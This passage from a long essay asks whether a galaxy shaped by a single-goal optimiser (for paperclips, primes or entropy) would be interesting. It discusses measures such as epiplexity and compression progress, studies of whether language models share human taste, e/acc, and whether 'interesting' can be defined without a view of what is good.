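Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that interestingness enters their definition through the observer's choice of scoring rule, ℓ. They write that the interesting features of an object are the ones the observer has decided are useful to learn. An observer can use the definition to judge whether a system will keep supplying what they care about, but only after deciding what that is.

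### When more computing power makes things duller

Observers also differ in how much they can compute. Sophistication ignores this, which is why it gives a low score to almost anything that a short program can produce. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, fix the problem by allowing the observer only a limited running time, T. Among all the probability models that run within that time, they pick the program P that minimises

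|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is the average number of bits the observer still needs to record the data X when using the program. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), the amount of structure this observer can extract. The second term measures how much of the data looks random to the observer.

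In Conway's Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid live or die by one simple rule that depends on their neighbours. An observer with unlimited computing power can predict everything by running the rule. An observer with less power can't run it far enough, and does better to learn how the objects that appear on the grid, such as the small shapes called gliders, move and collide. The weaker observer may therefore need a larger model than the stronger one, and extract more structure from the same data. If the optimiser became powerful enough to simulate whatever it encountered, it might find less and less to learn in a world that human scientists could go on learning about for ever.

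But an observer with too little computing power sees only noise. A pseudorandom generator, for example, is a program that stretches a short secret key into a long string that looks random. If secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, no observer with realistic computing power can tell the string from coin flips without the key. Finzi and colleagues prove that for such an observer almost all the information in the string is random, and its epiplexity is close to a small constant.

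Nobody could search through every possible program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. One method plots a network's error during training and measures the area between the curve and its final level. Estimating it this way makes epiplexity far easier to apply than sophistication, though the estimate depends on what neural networks can learn. Finzi and colleagues also warn that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not whether it is useful for any particular task.

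### Asking a model of human taste

How much an observer learns isn't enough to identify what people find interesting. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, point out that an agent could spend for ever learning to arrange silverware in slightly different ways. They think every formula for interestingness will have a flaw like this, and that a machine told to maximise the formula will exploit it. They propose asking a language model what is interesting instead, because it has learned from the large amount people have written about what interests and bores them.

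Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the building game *Minecraft*. They gave a learning agent 15 tasks they considered interesting (such as making a stone pickaxe), 90 boring variations (such as collecting seven pieces of wood), and 1,023 tasks at which it always failed. One version of the agent picked tasks at random. Another favoured tasks on which its success rate had recently changed, a simple measure of learning progress. The full OMNI version also used this measure, but added the language model GPT-3 to predict which tasks people would find interesting, and made those it classed as boring a thousand times less likely to be picked.

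They ran each version ten times. These are the median numbers of tasks on which the agent reached a success rate of at least 20%:

| How the agent picked tasks | Interesting tasks learned (out of 15) | Interesting and boring tasks learned (out of 105) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and GPT-3's judgement | 14 | 82 |

The agent that avoided boring tasks learned more tasks in total. In a second environment with 1,364 possible tasks, the totals were 1, 4 and 8. OMNI also did about as well as a version in which the researchers supplied the right answers about what was interesting.

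But the researchers had decided which tasks were interesting. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can recognise repetition much as the test's designers do, and that this helps an agent to learn. Zhang and colleagues got similar results when the boring tasks were combinations of other tasks or the same tasks under different names. These are easy cases, because hardly anyone would call collecting a seventh piece of wood a new challenge. A later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a model write new tasks as code, then asks a model whether each one is interestingly different from the most similar tasks in its archive.

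Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, used a similar approach to find interesting artificial worlds. Their method, ASAL, relies on CLIP, a model that has learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures with similar content get similar lists. ASAL can search for a world that matches a written description, for a set of worlds that look as different as possible from one another, or for a single world that keeps changing. In the last case it compares each picture of the world with all the earlier ones:

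score = the average over times T of the highest similarity between picture T and any earlier picture

The world with the lowest score is the most open-ended. Kumar and colleagues scored all 262,144 automata of the same general type as the Game of Life. The Game of Life, which has fascinated people for decades, ranked among the 5% most open-ended. This is mildly encouraging, but that 5% contains about 13,000 automata, and nobody has shown that people would find most of the others fascinating.

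Kumar and colleagues also repeated their search for varied worlds with a second picture model and with raw pixels. They thought the variety found with either their original model or the second one was much closer to what a person would recognise than the variety found with pixels. They say their approach "outsources the subjectivity" to the way the model represents pictures, which stands in for the observer. A follow-up, *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), uses another model to propose each new target for the search, so a person no longer has to.

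### Do models and people agree?

OMNI and ASAL work only as well as their models imitate human interest, and two studies from 2025 tested this directly. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with some college mathematics and 12 language models to rate how interesting problems were from 0 to 100. The models' average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. Average ratings from half of the people accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's, so the best models did about as well as one could hope. However, there were only 18 problems, and one of them was "What is 28 + 13?", which is so obviously dull that it makes it easier for a model to appear to share people's taste.

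The models did worse at matching the range of opinions. Mishra and colleagues calculated how far, on average, a model's ratings would have to move to match people's. The distance was 9.5 points between two halves of the human group and 21.2 for GPT-5. Only one small model, Mistral 7B, came close to the human figure. Pools of several models did much better, and the best pools were about as close to people as people were to one another. The models that reason at length before answering also came close to equating interest with difficulty. Their ratings of one accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the other, compared with 47% for the average person.

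The agreement was weaker for pictures. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2025) used 1,000 photographs from Flickr. People and GPT-4o both called nearly all of them interesting when judging them one at a time, so the researchers showed people 2,500 pairs and asked which photograph was more interesting. GPT-4o picked the one that most people preferred in 66.2% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing, and in 73.8% of pairs where at least four out of five people agreed. These figures exclude the 36% of pairs for which GPT-4o chose whichever photograph came second, even when the order was swapped.

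Abdullahu and Grabner also told GPT-4o to answer as a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, and in one of two age groups. On 116 pairs of everyday photographs, it gave the same answers every time. People agreed about only 56.3% of the pairs in the main study, so there were many differences in taste for GPT-4o to imitate. Newer models may be better at imitating them. But a search that relies on one model's judgement uses a single observer in place of many people who disagree with each other, and it may not be clear whose taste that observer has.

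Herrmann and Schmidhuber object to OMNI for a different reason. They want a machine that can keep improving itself, and they doubt that it would learn most from the same things people would. A language model also can't inspect itself to tell what it is about to understand. Zhang and colleagues, who chose people rather than the machine as the observer, could reply that they never wanted an agent that pursues whatever suits its own way of learning, because it might spend its time on something as dull as silverware.

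### Whose interest counts

Hughes and colleagues use the example of a system that designs aircraft to illustrate how much the observer matters. A mouse might find every design new but could never learn the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering would find the designs both new and learnable, so only the student would call the system open-ended. A superintelligent alien would understand the designs but might have seen them all before.

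Two observers can also rank the same two objects in opposite orders. One object is the million-bit string from the automaton, and the other is a million bits that a secure pseudorandom generator produced from a 256-bit key. A human visitor to the converted galaxy finds both strings. The visitor doesn't know the automaton's rule but can work it out, and doesn't have the key. The optimiser already knows the automaton and its 500-bit description. It also has the key in its records but hasn't yet noticed that the key generates the other string.

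| Observer | Bits saved on the automaton's string | Bits saved on the pseudorandom string | More interesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human visitor | about 997,600 | 0 | Automaton |
| Optimiser | 0 | over 999,000 | Pseudorandom string |

Neither observer is mistaken. Compression progress gives the correct number in all four cases, but it doesn't determine which string is more interesting overall.

An observer with unlimited computing power would not work as a neutral judge, because it would have nothing to learn from either string. It would try all 2^256 keys at once and immediately find the shortest description of both. It would have nothing to learn from mathematics either. Averaging over every possible observer instead would require us to decide how much weight to give to mice, students and optimisers.

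Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers because they want systems whose products are valuable to people and to society. That choice is reasonable, but it relies on a judgement about what is valuable. The optimiser's archive is one of the most interesting objects in the galaxy to a human observer and one of the dullest to the optimiser, and nothing in the archive determines which observer we should use.

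## What do prime-number and entropy maximisers show?

Paperclips are a dull subject, so a galaxy full of them sounds dull before anyone has worked out how the optimiser would behave. Maximising prime numbers or entropy is a fairer test of the hopeful view. Mathematicians have studied prime numbers (whole numbers above 1 that only 1 and themselves divide) for over two thousand years and still find surprises. Entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy and matter have spread out, and some people claim that living things exist to increase it. If an optimiser with one of these goals still left a boring universe, a dull subject would not be the reason.

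Yudkowsky used a prime-number goal in a 2008 parable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*. The Pebblesorters care above all about making correct heaps of pebbles, but can't say what makes a heap correct. The correct heaps are the prime ones, though Yudkowsky never tells the reader this. A leader once persuaded the Pebblesorters that 91 (7 × 13) was correct, and it took them centuries to change their minds. They fought a nuclear war over 1957, which ended when a philosopher put a heap of 19 next to a heap of 103, the two prime factors of 1957.

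He wrote the parable to mock the idea that a clever enough AI would automatically share its makers' values, but it also shows how interest can run out. One commenter hadn't noticed the primes until another reader mentioned them. The list of approved heaps then became much shorter to describe, which is compression progress, and afterwards no new heap could surprise the commenter. The parable's wars and philosophers are still fun to read about.

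In a passage from their 2025 book quoted in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Yudkowsky and Soares return to the idea and say that most alien species probably wouldn't choose to have a large prime number of stones in every home. People can find primes fascinating and still think this is pointless to want.

### Would a prime-seeking civilisation be dull?

Yudkowsky (2009) claimed in *Value is Fragile* that a future without human values would very probably look dull and pointless. Tim Tyler, who thought any efficient searcher would show something like boredom, replied that the dull goals are those an agent can finish, such as counting to ten and stopping. He argued that a goal that made an agent spread across the galaxy would require science, engineering and space travel. "A prime-seeking civilisation" might lose a war with aliens or suffer a mutiny because its goal is an arbitrary burden,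 but he thought it would still have all the interesting technology. Tyler added that making paperclips is no more boring than making copies of DNA, which he considered the aim of most living things.

One person answered that there would be no scientists in the ordinary sense, only expanding machinery with nobody to enjoy a discovery. Another was unsure, because if we had never met humans, we might have wrongly guessed that evolution could produce clever social animals without experiences. A third pointed out that the optimiser wouldn't need many scientists and could delete them once they had learned everything useful. They thought a universe filled with DNA in the form of identical bacteria would be worth no more than a lifeless one.

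The point about deleting the scientists is the strongest objection to Tyler's argument, because it applies whether or not the scientists are conscious. All the technology he describes could exist and still occupy only a tiny part of the future. How much of it would exist depends on the exact goal, and "maximise primes" could mean at least three things.

### A list of every prime

Suppose the optimiser wants the longest possible list of primes, starting from 2 and leaving none out, and has 10^50 bits of memory. (At the density of a modern hard drive, that much memory would weigh about as much as 150,000 Suns.) Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime, and each takes log₂ N bits to write down. The whole list up to N therefore takes about

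(N / ln N) × log₂ N = N / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 N bits

The list would reach about 7 × 10^49 and contain about 6 × 10^47 primes, but a short program can reproduce it. The program needs a rule for finding primes, which might take a few hundred bits, and about 166 bits to specify where to stop. If the optimiser turned the galaxy into hard drives, it would have over 300,000 times as much memory, but the program would need only about 18 more bits.

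Logical depth, which measures how long a near-shortest program takes to run, is hardly any higher for the list of primes than for a string of coin flips. Finding the primes by crossing out the multiples of each one would take about 3 × 10^50 steps, while printing 10^50 coin flips would take about 10^50.

The list would be less useful to mathematicians than its size suggests. A formula that goes back to Gauss estimates how many primes there are below any given number. The estimate is slightly too high everywhere anyone has checked, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it switches between too high and too low infinitely often. The first known switch is near 1.4 × 10^316, far beyond the end of the list, so someone who studied only the list would probably conclude, wrongly, that the estimate is always too high.

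### The largest prime

An optimiser might instead want to find the largest prime it can. There is no largest prime, so it could never finish. In October 2024 the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, a volunteer computing project, announced a new record:

2^136,279,841 − 1

This number has 41,024,320 decimal digits. Primes that are one less than a power of two, called Mersenne primes, have an unusually quick test. The test starts with 4, then repeatedly squares the result, subtracts 2 and keeps the remainder after dividing by the candidate. For this candidate, the remainder after 136,279,839 rounds is zero, which proves that it is prime.

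In binary, the record prime is a row of 136,279,841 ones. The row itself is very dull, and a program can print it almost immediately given the exponent, which takes 28 bits. A row with one fewer digit looks the same but is divisible by 3. The first row is interesting because it is prime and because of the work it took to find that out, neither of which is visible in the ones.

The agent's work might be interesting even if the row of primes it produces isn't. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, it has a reason to study number theory, because a better theorem about Mersenne primes could save it an enormous amount of searching. Without a better method, though, it would find few primes. Searching exponents twice as large takes roughly eight times as much computing, and a widely used but unproved conjecture predicts fewer than two new Mersenne primes for each doubling. Suppose the agent converts the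 galaxy's whole mass to energy and uses it to run ordinary computers as efficiently as physics allows at 3 degrees above absolute zero. That would allow roughly 10^80 operations, enough to search exponents up to around 10^26. The agent should then have found about 150 Mersenne primes, compared with the 52 known after the 2024 discovery. A million times as much computing would add only about a dozen.

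### Theorems about primes

The strongest case for an interesting universe is an AI whose goal is to prove theorems about primes. It would never run out of problems, and it couldn't avoid them because solving them is its goal. Its archive would also be very deep if the proofs took long searches to find and no short program could find them quickly. The mathematician who used Lévy flights to defend boredom in 2022 admitted to finding many things interesting that most people hate, and someone with those tastes might love a galaxy full of these proofs.

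But an optimiser needs a number to maximise. If the number is how many theorems it has proved, the easiest to prove are "2 is prime", "3 is prime", "5 is prime" and so on, so the agent would end up listing primes again. If longer proofs score more, it could pad its proofs with pointless steps. If it is scored on a fixed list of famous open problems, it may solve all it can and then have nothing left to do except check its answers.

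A better score might reward each theorem for how much it shortens the proofs of others. Like mathematicians, this score would favour useful ideas over a large number of theorems. But someone still has to choose the other theorems. If most of them have the form "this number is prime", the highest-scoring discovery is a quick test for primes, and the agent has little reason to study anything else. A mathematician would choose theorems that seem important or surprising. The galaxy could then be rich in mathematics, but the score would depend on a mathematician's judgement about what is interesting.

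### Black holes beat cities

An agent that maximises total entropy should make black holes, even though stars, storms, animals and cities also increase entropy. In *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* (2010), Chas Egan and Charles Lineweaver estimated the entropy of everything in the observable universe in units of Boltzmann's constant, each worth about 1.44 bits. All the stars together have about 10^81 units, the light left over from the Big Bang has about 5 × 10^89, and the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies have about 3 × 10^104.

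A black hole's entropy rises with the square of its mass:

S ≈ 10^77 × (mass in Suns)²

A hundred black holes, each as heavy as the Sun, have a total of 10^79 units of entropy. Merging them into one would raise that to about 10^81. The optimiser should therefore push as much of the galaxy as it can into a single black hole. A hole containing 10^41 kilograms of matter would have about 3 × 10^98 units, around 10^32 times as much entropy as the same matter made into paperclips at room temperature.

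A city that used ten gigawatts and released all of it as heat at room temperature would produce about 8 × 10^47 units of entropy over ten billion years. The agent could produce the same amount by crushing an asteroid 16 kilometres across into a black hole, so it would have no reason to build the city, except perhaps to house the engineers needed to do this.

Physicists can describe a settled black hole from outside using only its mass, spin and electric charge. Its enormous entropy corresponds to a vast number of hidden arrangements that look the same from outside. Maximising total entropy therefore leads to something that looks as simple as the fully mixed coffee. Eventually the hole evaporates into thin radiation, which has somewhat more entropy but is no more varied.

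### Producing entropy as fast as possible

Perhaps the agent should instead care about how fast it produces entropy. The maximum entropy production principle is the idea that some systems with energy flowing through them settle into whichever state produces entropy fastest. It is more specific than the second law of thermodynamics, which only rules out a decrease in the entropy of an isolated system.

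The Earth's climate gives the standard example. Winds and currents carry heat from the tropics to the poles. If they carried none, this flow would produce no entropy. If they carried so much that the whole planet had one temperature, it would again produce none, because entropy production needs a temperature difference. Suppose the difference would be 60 degrees without any flow, and each unit of flow F reduces it by one degree. Entropy production is then roughly proportional to

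F × (60 − F)

which is largest at F = 30. Garth Paltridge found in 1975 that a simple climate model adjusted to maximise entropy production came out looking much like the real climate. The principle's status as a general law is much less secure. One commenter under *In Praise of Boredom* objected that physicists don't have an agreed definition of entropy for systems far from equilibrium. They also thought that Roderick Dewar's well-known derivation of the principle relied on special assumptions, and said that by choosing the assumptions they could derive all kinds of principles.

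Another participant asked whether the Earth generates much more entropy than Venus. A simple estimate divides the sunlight a planet absorbs by the temperature at which it radiates the heat away, then subtracts the small amount of entropy that arrived with the sunlight. This gives about 0.9 watts per degree for each square metre of the Earth and 0.65 for Venus, whose bright clouds reflect about three-quarters of its sunlight. The Earth does generate more, but a lifeless Earth painted black would generate about 1.2. An entropy maximiser that only had sunlight to work with would therefore cover the planet in something darker than forest.

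Outside the planet, the fastest way to produce entropy is again to drop matter into a black hole. A kilogram of hydrogen dropped into the one at the centre of the Milky Way produces about 3 × 10^18 times as much entropy as fusing it and releasing the heat at room temperature. Moving stars there quickly would take the agent a great deal of engineering. This phase could be spectacular, but it ends when the matter runs out.

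### Tyler and Ghatanathoah

In 2011 Tyler added to his comment about boredom that our civilisation maximises entropy, which "hardly seems much more interesting" than paperclips. The commenter Ghatanathoah replied that people are trying to have fun and entropy is a side effect. Cows produce methane, but nobody would say that they act to maximise it. Fusion physicists want cheap electricity, and would be delighted to get it with less waste.

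Tyler answered that natural selection can favour destroying sources of energy directly, not just as a side effect, since an organism that uses something up first leaves less for its competitors. He described pleasure as a means of getting animals to reproduce, and reproduction as ultimately a means of producing entropy. Ghatanathoah thought this confused two meanings of "goal". A person foresees a future and acts to bring it about, whereas evolution has a goal only as a figure of speech. Even if evolution gave people their desires in order to produce entropy, people still desire things other than entropy.

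A third participant disputed the facts about ecosystems, noting that plant-eating animals crop grassland that could otherwise be absorbing sunlight, and that living things store energy as acorns and fossil fuels. They also thought the principle too vague to predict whether humanity's successors would burn through the solar system's resources quickly or save them for a long future. Tyler replied that animals eventually led to oil drilling and nuclear power, and that organisms eat what they store. He compared the principle to natural selection, which explains a lot without predicting every detail. That is a reasonable defence of a useful principle, but if the principle fits both saving resources and using them up quickly, we can't use it to predict much about what an entropy-producing future would contain.

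Ghatanathoah then posed a moral test in which aliens offer to blow up a distant star if a person tortures fifty children to death. The explosion would create more entropy than the person could in a lifetime. Tyler said that explosions are usually a bad way to maximise entropy in the long run, because they destroy living things that would produce more. When Ghatanathoah specified that the star was too far away to harm anything living, Tyler still gave no direct answer. Ghatanathoah was horrified but didn't believe that Tyler would ever hurt a child.

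Tyler eventually explained that he had meant that "optimisation processes with simple targets can produce vast complexity", such as machine intelligence and space travel. He compared this to the Game of Life and Go, where simple rules lead to complicated play. He had never offered entropy as a moral goal, he said, or meant that human civilisation is uninteresting. Ghatanathoah called this a much better explanation and agreed that the point about complexity wasn't a moral claim, but pointed out that Tyler had also said there was no good reason to expect a "worthless, valueless future", which is a value judgement. They added that machines are much less interesting than the things people do, and that people want complexity mainly for other things, such as novelty.

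Tyler's clarified claim is sensible and doesn't need the entropy principle. Arun's example of evolution and music supports it just as well. A commenter under *On the fragility of values* made the same general point with carbon dioxide, which the modern world produces in vast amounts although nobody is trying to maximise it. An optimiser could likewise produce many interesting things while pursuing some other goal.

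The comparison with the Game of Life is weaker, because the game has simple rules but no target. An agent that could edit the cells and wanted as many live ones as possible would fill the grid, then keep refilling it, because crowded cells die under the rules. Go does have a simple target, but it also has an opponent. A simple target can lead to vast complexity when reaching it takes complicated means, as it has in evolution for billions of years. A galaxy-wide optimiser might need such means only briefly if its best plan is to drop everything into a black hole.

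### Effective accelerationism

Some people do treat the thermodynamics as a guide to what we should do. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022, whose supporters want technology, including AI, to advance as fast as possible. Its founding texts include *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which the physicist Guillaume Verdon co-wrote under the name Beff Jezos. The text urges people to follow the "will of the universe", a supposed thermodynamic tendency towards larger and smarter civilisations that capture more and more usable energy. It gives no special priority to biological life, and predicts that intelligence will move to other materials as it spreads to the stars.

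The *Notes* draw on the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter driven by an outside source of energy can, under some conditions, arrange itself to absorb and release more of that energy. But England's results don't show that life maximises waste heat. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2013), he derived a minimum amount of heat that anything must release when it copies itself, and estimated that *E. coli* releases less than six times this minimum. A bacterium that wastes less of its food has more left for growing.

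An obvious objection is that the existence of a natural tendency isn't a reason to help it along. Gravity pulls people downstairs, but that doesn't mean they should fall. If the tendency is unstoppable, it doesn't need our help, and if we can change its course, we have to decide whether to. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a related criticism in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He shares much of the movement's enthusiasm, but argues that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and wants people to favour defensive technologies over offensive ones.

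A supporter could reply that nobody in the movement wants a giant black hole. The *Notes* speak of turning energy into *utility*, and of spreading intelligence and consciousness. On this reading, energy use is only a rough sign of a thriving civilisation, as national income is a rough sign of a prosperous country. This view is much more attractive, but its appeal comes from utility and consciousness, which thermodynamics doesn't supply. It is also risky to make a rough sign of something good an optimiser's goal, because an AI that maximised energy use could keep the reactors running and remove the civilisation.

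### Random records

An AI programmer might mean entropy in Shannon's sense, which measures how unpredictable a source is. Random bits have the highest possible entropy in this sense, so the optimiser would fill its memory with them, perhaps by recording radioactive decays.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber list rarity among the proposed criteria for interestingness. The records would also score highest on this criterion, because practically no two of the million-bit files would be the same, though they would all look like static to a visitor.

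Even this much random text wouldn't contain wonderful books by accident. If each character takes 8 bits, a particular 20-character phrase should turn up about 70 times in 10^50 bits, but a particular 40-character phrase has about one chance in 2 × 10^46 of turning up. Even the 20-character phrase would be useless as a discovery, because giving its position takes about as many bits as writing it out.

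In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky warned that abandoning all human standards would leave "perfect noise", and described a universe full of paperclips as moral noise. Identical paperclips are the opposite of noise in the technical sense, but a universe of paperclips and a universe of noise would both bore a human visitor, because neither leaves anything to learn.

### Keeping options open

Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a more lively kind of entropy maximiser in *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013). Instead of counting arrangements in the present, they counted possible *paths* into the future. At each moment, an imaginary force pushes the system towards states from which more varied futures are possible:

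F = T ∇S(τ)

Here S(τ) is the entropy of all the paths the system could follow over the next period τ, ∇S(τ) points in the direction in which that entropy rises fastest, and T sets how strong the push is.

For example, a walker in a corridor of five squares can stay put or move one square left or right at each step, but can't walk through the end walls. There are nine possible two-step paths from the middle square but only five from an end square. If all paths are equally likely, the middle has an entropy of log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits and the end has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, so the force pushes the walker towards the middle.

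In simulations, the same force kept a pole balanced upright on a moving cart. It also made a disc use a smaller disc as a tool to free a third disc from a narrow tube, and made two discs work together to pull down an object that neither could get alone. Wissner-Gross and Freer hadn't given the systems any of these tasks. The force is a hypothetical addition to ordinary physics, so real discs don't behave like this, but an AI could adopt the same rule as a goal.

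This optimiser would avoid the black hole, because matter that has fallen in can't be used for anything else. It would invent new tools, since each one opens up more futures. If it looked far enough ahead, it might take the stars apart to save their hydrogen. But after that, it would have no reason under this goal to choose any of the futures it had kept available, just as the walker reaches the middle of the corridor and stays near it. The galaxy could become a huge store of fuel and equipment that the optimiser never puts to any particular use.

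The result also depends on what counts as a different future. If every collision counts, the molecules in a tank of hot gas can follow vastly more paths than the people in a concert hall, so an AI that counted molecules might prefer the gas. In the simulations, the researchers counted the positions of the cart, the pole and the discs, which are the features a person would notice.

### Where the measures and our reactions differ

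The table compares the finished universes, except that it shows the fast entropy producer while it is still operating. Apparent complexity is the complexity that remains after smoothing out the fine detail. Compression progress is the progress a human visitor with scientific training could make, and the last column is a guess at how most such visitors would react.

| What fills the galaxy | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Apparent complexity | Compression progress | Likely human reaction |
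|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | Low | About that of one paperclip | Low | Little after the first | Dull |
| List of primes | Low | Little more than the time to print it | Low | None for someone who knows about primes | Briefly impressive |
| One record prime | Low | Little more than the time to print it | Low | None from the digits | Dull to look at, remarkable to know |
| Varied theorems with proofs | Low to moderate | Very high if the proofs were hard to find | Low from a distance | Very large | Fascinating to people who can follow them |
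| One black hole | Very high for its exact state | Probably low | Low | Little | Awe, then boredom |
| Fast entropy production, halfway through | High | High if the machinery was hard to invent | High | Large | Exciting while it lasts |
| Random records | Highest possible | Little more than the time to print them | Low | None | Dull |
| Options kept open | Low apart from tools and archives | High if the tools were hard to invent | Low to moderate | Large from the tools | Impressive but pointless |

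Kolmogorov complexity matches people's reactions least well. It ranks the random records far above the theorems, although hardly anyone would rather read the records. Apparent complexity sensibly gives the random records a low score, but it also gives the theorems a low score if the blur is wide enough.

Logical depth and compression progress do better, and both rank the theorems near the top. But people like the record prime for the discovery that it is prime, and both measure only the row of ones. Compression progress could rise if the visitor also received the proof and the history of the search, but someone would first have to decide that these belong to the object being measured.

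The galaxy of kept options shows the opposite gap. It scores highly on compression progress because its tools would teach a visitor a great deal, yet many people would feel that it was a waste. They could agree with every number in its row and still want somebody to use the tools for something.

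## Can "interesting" be defined without saying what is good?

Someone can find the tools in the galaxy of kept options interesting without thinking they make the galaxy worth having. Whether those two opinions are consistent depends on what "interesting" means.

### Three meanings

Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, and for over thirty years hardly any biologist took notice. Was his paper interesting in 1890? It aroused almost no interest. It would have aroused a lot in any biologist who saw what it implied about heredity, as it did after 1900. Most people would now add that it had deserved interest all along. So when people call something interesting, they can mean that it

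- arouses interest in someone,
- would arouse interest in a given kind of mind that came across it, or
- deserves interest, whether or not anyone would ever take any.

A slot machine can hold a player's attention for eight hours, and would hold the attention of many similar people, but few of them would say it deserved that time.

Whether something does or would interest a given kind of mind is a psychological question. Once someone had chosen the kind of mind to test, an experimenter could answer it without any opinion about what is good. The choice matters, because the human visitor and the optimiser ranked the same two strings in opposite orders. But saying that something deserves interest is a value judgement, because it means that giving it attention would be worthwhile.

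If a future only had to arouse interest, an optimiser could achieve that with few resources. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a man called Peer lives on as software and has a program that gives him a new passion from time to time. One passion has him happily carving table legs by the hundred thousand. An optimiser could build one mind like Peer's and make it permanently enthralled by the paperclips.

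Bostrom takes up this kind of case in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about life after technology has solved every practical problem, including the feeling of boredom. He thinks a separate worry would remain, that a life might be boring even if the person living it never felt bored, and he counts interestingness, along with purpose and meaning, among the values people might fear losing. The worry makes sense, but it doesn't prove that anything deserves interest, since someone who calls Peer's life boring may only mean that it would bore them.

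### A dilemma

Some people want to say that an AI's future would "at least be interesting" without first arguing about what is good. They face the following argument:

1. A definition of "interesting" either relies on a view about what is worth wanting or it doesn't.
2. If it doesn't, some futures that practically nobody wants will count as very interesting.
3. Anyone who changes the definition to exclude those futures has taken a side on what is worth wanting.
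4. A definition is no help in choosing between futures unless it excludes the ones that nobody wants.

It follows that no value-free definition can help anyone choose between futures.

Several futures described above, such as the brain full of halting times, score well though nobody wants them. There is a general reason to expect such futures: the formal measures count bits or steps of computation, and a record of a mind in agony can take as many of either as a record of the same mind in bliss. Adding people in constant pain to a high-scoring future gives us no reason to expect a lower score unless the formula refers to pain in some way. This doesn't show that bad futures are common among the high scorers, but an optimiser would choose one whenever it scored slightly better or needed slightly fewer resources.

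Suffering can also help make a future interesting. An essay on LessWrong compares two worlds. In the first, a hundred thousand monks sit in the deepest meditative bliss and nothing ever happens. In the second, trillions of people live across a galaxy where great houses scheme and fight. It has splendid art but also slavery, and average happiness is barely above zero. The essayist thinks most people would prefer the second world to exist, even if they wouldn't choose to live there.

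Anyone who enjoys reading about the Wars of the Roses will understand the preference. But even the essayist, an enthusiast for interestingness, limits it out of concern for pain and fairness. The essayist sees interest as a luxury, because a person in a torture chamber only wants to get out and doesn't care how inventive the torturer is. It would also be unfair if some people suffered and others enjoyed the story. The essayist concludes that the world already has far too much suffering for the interest it yields.

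It is worth knowing how many people want interest for its own sake. The psychologist Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues (2020), in *Happiness, Meaning, and Psychological Richness*, asked people in nine countries which of three lives they would ideally want. A psychologically rich life is one full of varied and interesting experiences that change how a person sees the world. These are the ranges across the nine countries:

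| Kind of life | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Happy | about 50% to 70% |
| Meaningful | about 14% to 39% |
| Psychologically rich | about 7% to 17% |

In another study, Oishi and colleagues asked people what they most regretted and how undoing it would have changed their lives. About 28% of Americans and 35% of Koreans said their lives would have been psychologically richer. The minority who chose the rich life seem to want interest for itself, since they picked it over happiness and meaning. But people could choose only one life, and only for themselves, so the figures don't show how much interest the others would want alongside happiness, or what anyone would want for a galaxy.

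Someone can define "interesting" in a way that excludes a bad future without taking a side on what is good. Suppose they define an interesting future as one that would fascinate physicists and that at least half the people now alive would accept. A pollster who thought the public had terrible values could still apply this definition correctly, just as an atheist can report which foods a religion forbids, because it refers to people's values without assuming they are right. People who use the definition take a side only when they recommend one future over another because of it. They then need a reason to rely on a poll of people alive now rather than, say, one from 1700, when many people accepted slavery.

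Many people would also deny that a definition has to exclude bad futures. Earthquakes are interesting, and Schmidhuber deliberately left the pleasure of a hot bath out of compression progress. Someone who agrees with him can define "interesting" without mentioning value and accept that some interesting futures would be horrible. But they can't then offer interest as a consolation. People say "at least it would be interesting" to make the news slightly better, as they say "at least it was quick", and this works only if interest has some value. The hopeful person need only claim that interest is one good among several, so that a future could have it and still be terrible overall. That is much more plausible than claiming that every interesting future is good, but it is still a claim about value.

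According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* entry, the British philosopher G. E. Moore held that goodness is simple and that nobody can analyse it in non-moral terms. His best-known argument is that, whatever property someone offers as a definition of "good", we can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. For example, we can sensibly ask "This galaxy would save a visitor 10^40 bits, but is it good?", but not "He is an unmarried man, but is he a bachelor?" The argument doesn't rule out a formula that captures value, since people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it was. But chemists had strong evidence that water and H₂O always went together, whereas we have examples of high scores without anything good.

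### Interest as a good

In *The Interesting and the Pleasant*, the philosopher Lorraine Besser defends the modest claim. She argues that interesting experiences are valuable to have in the same way as pleasant ones, but that the interesting is a separate value. Hedonists assume that an experience can feel good or bad only by being pleasant or painful. A harrowing documentary looks like a counterexample, because someone may get no pleasure from it and still be glad to have seen it. A hedonist can reply that the viewer secretly enjoys the understanding. This is hard to refute, but if every experience that people value must contain some pleasure, no example could count against hedonism. The claim that everyone who replays Mario Kart must be finding hidden novelty has the same weakness.

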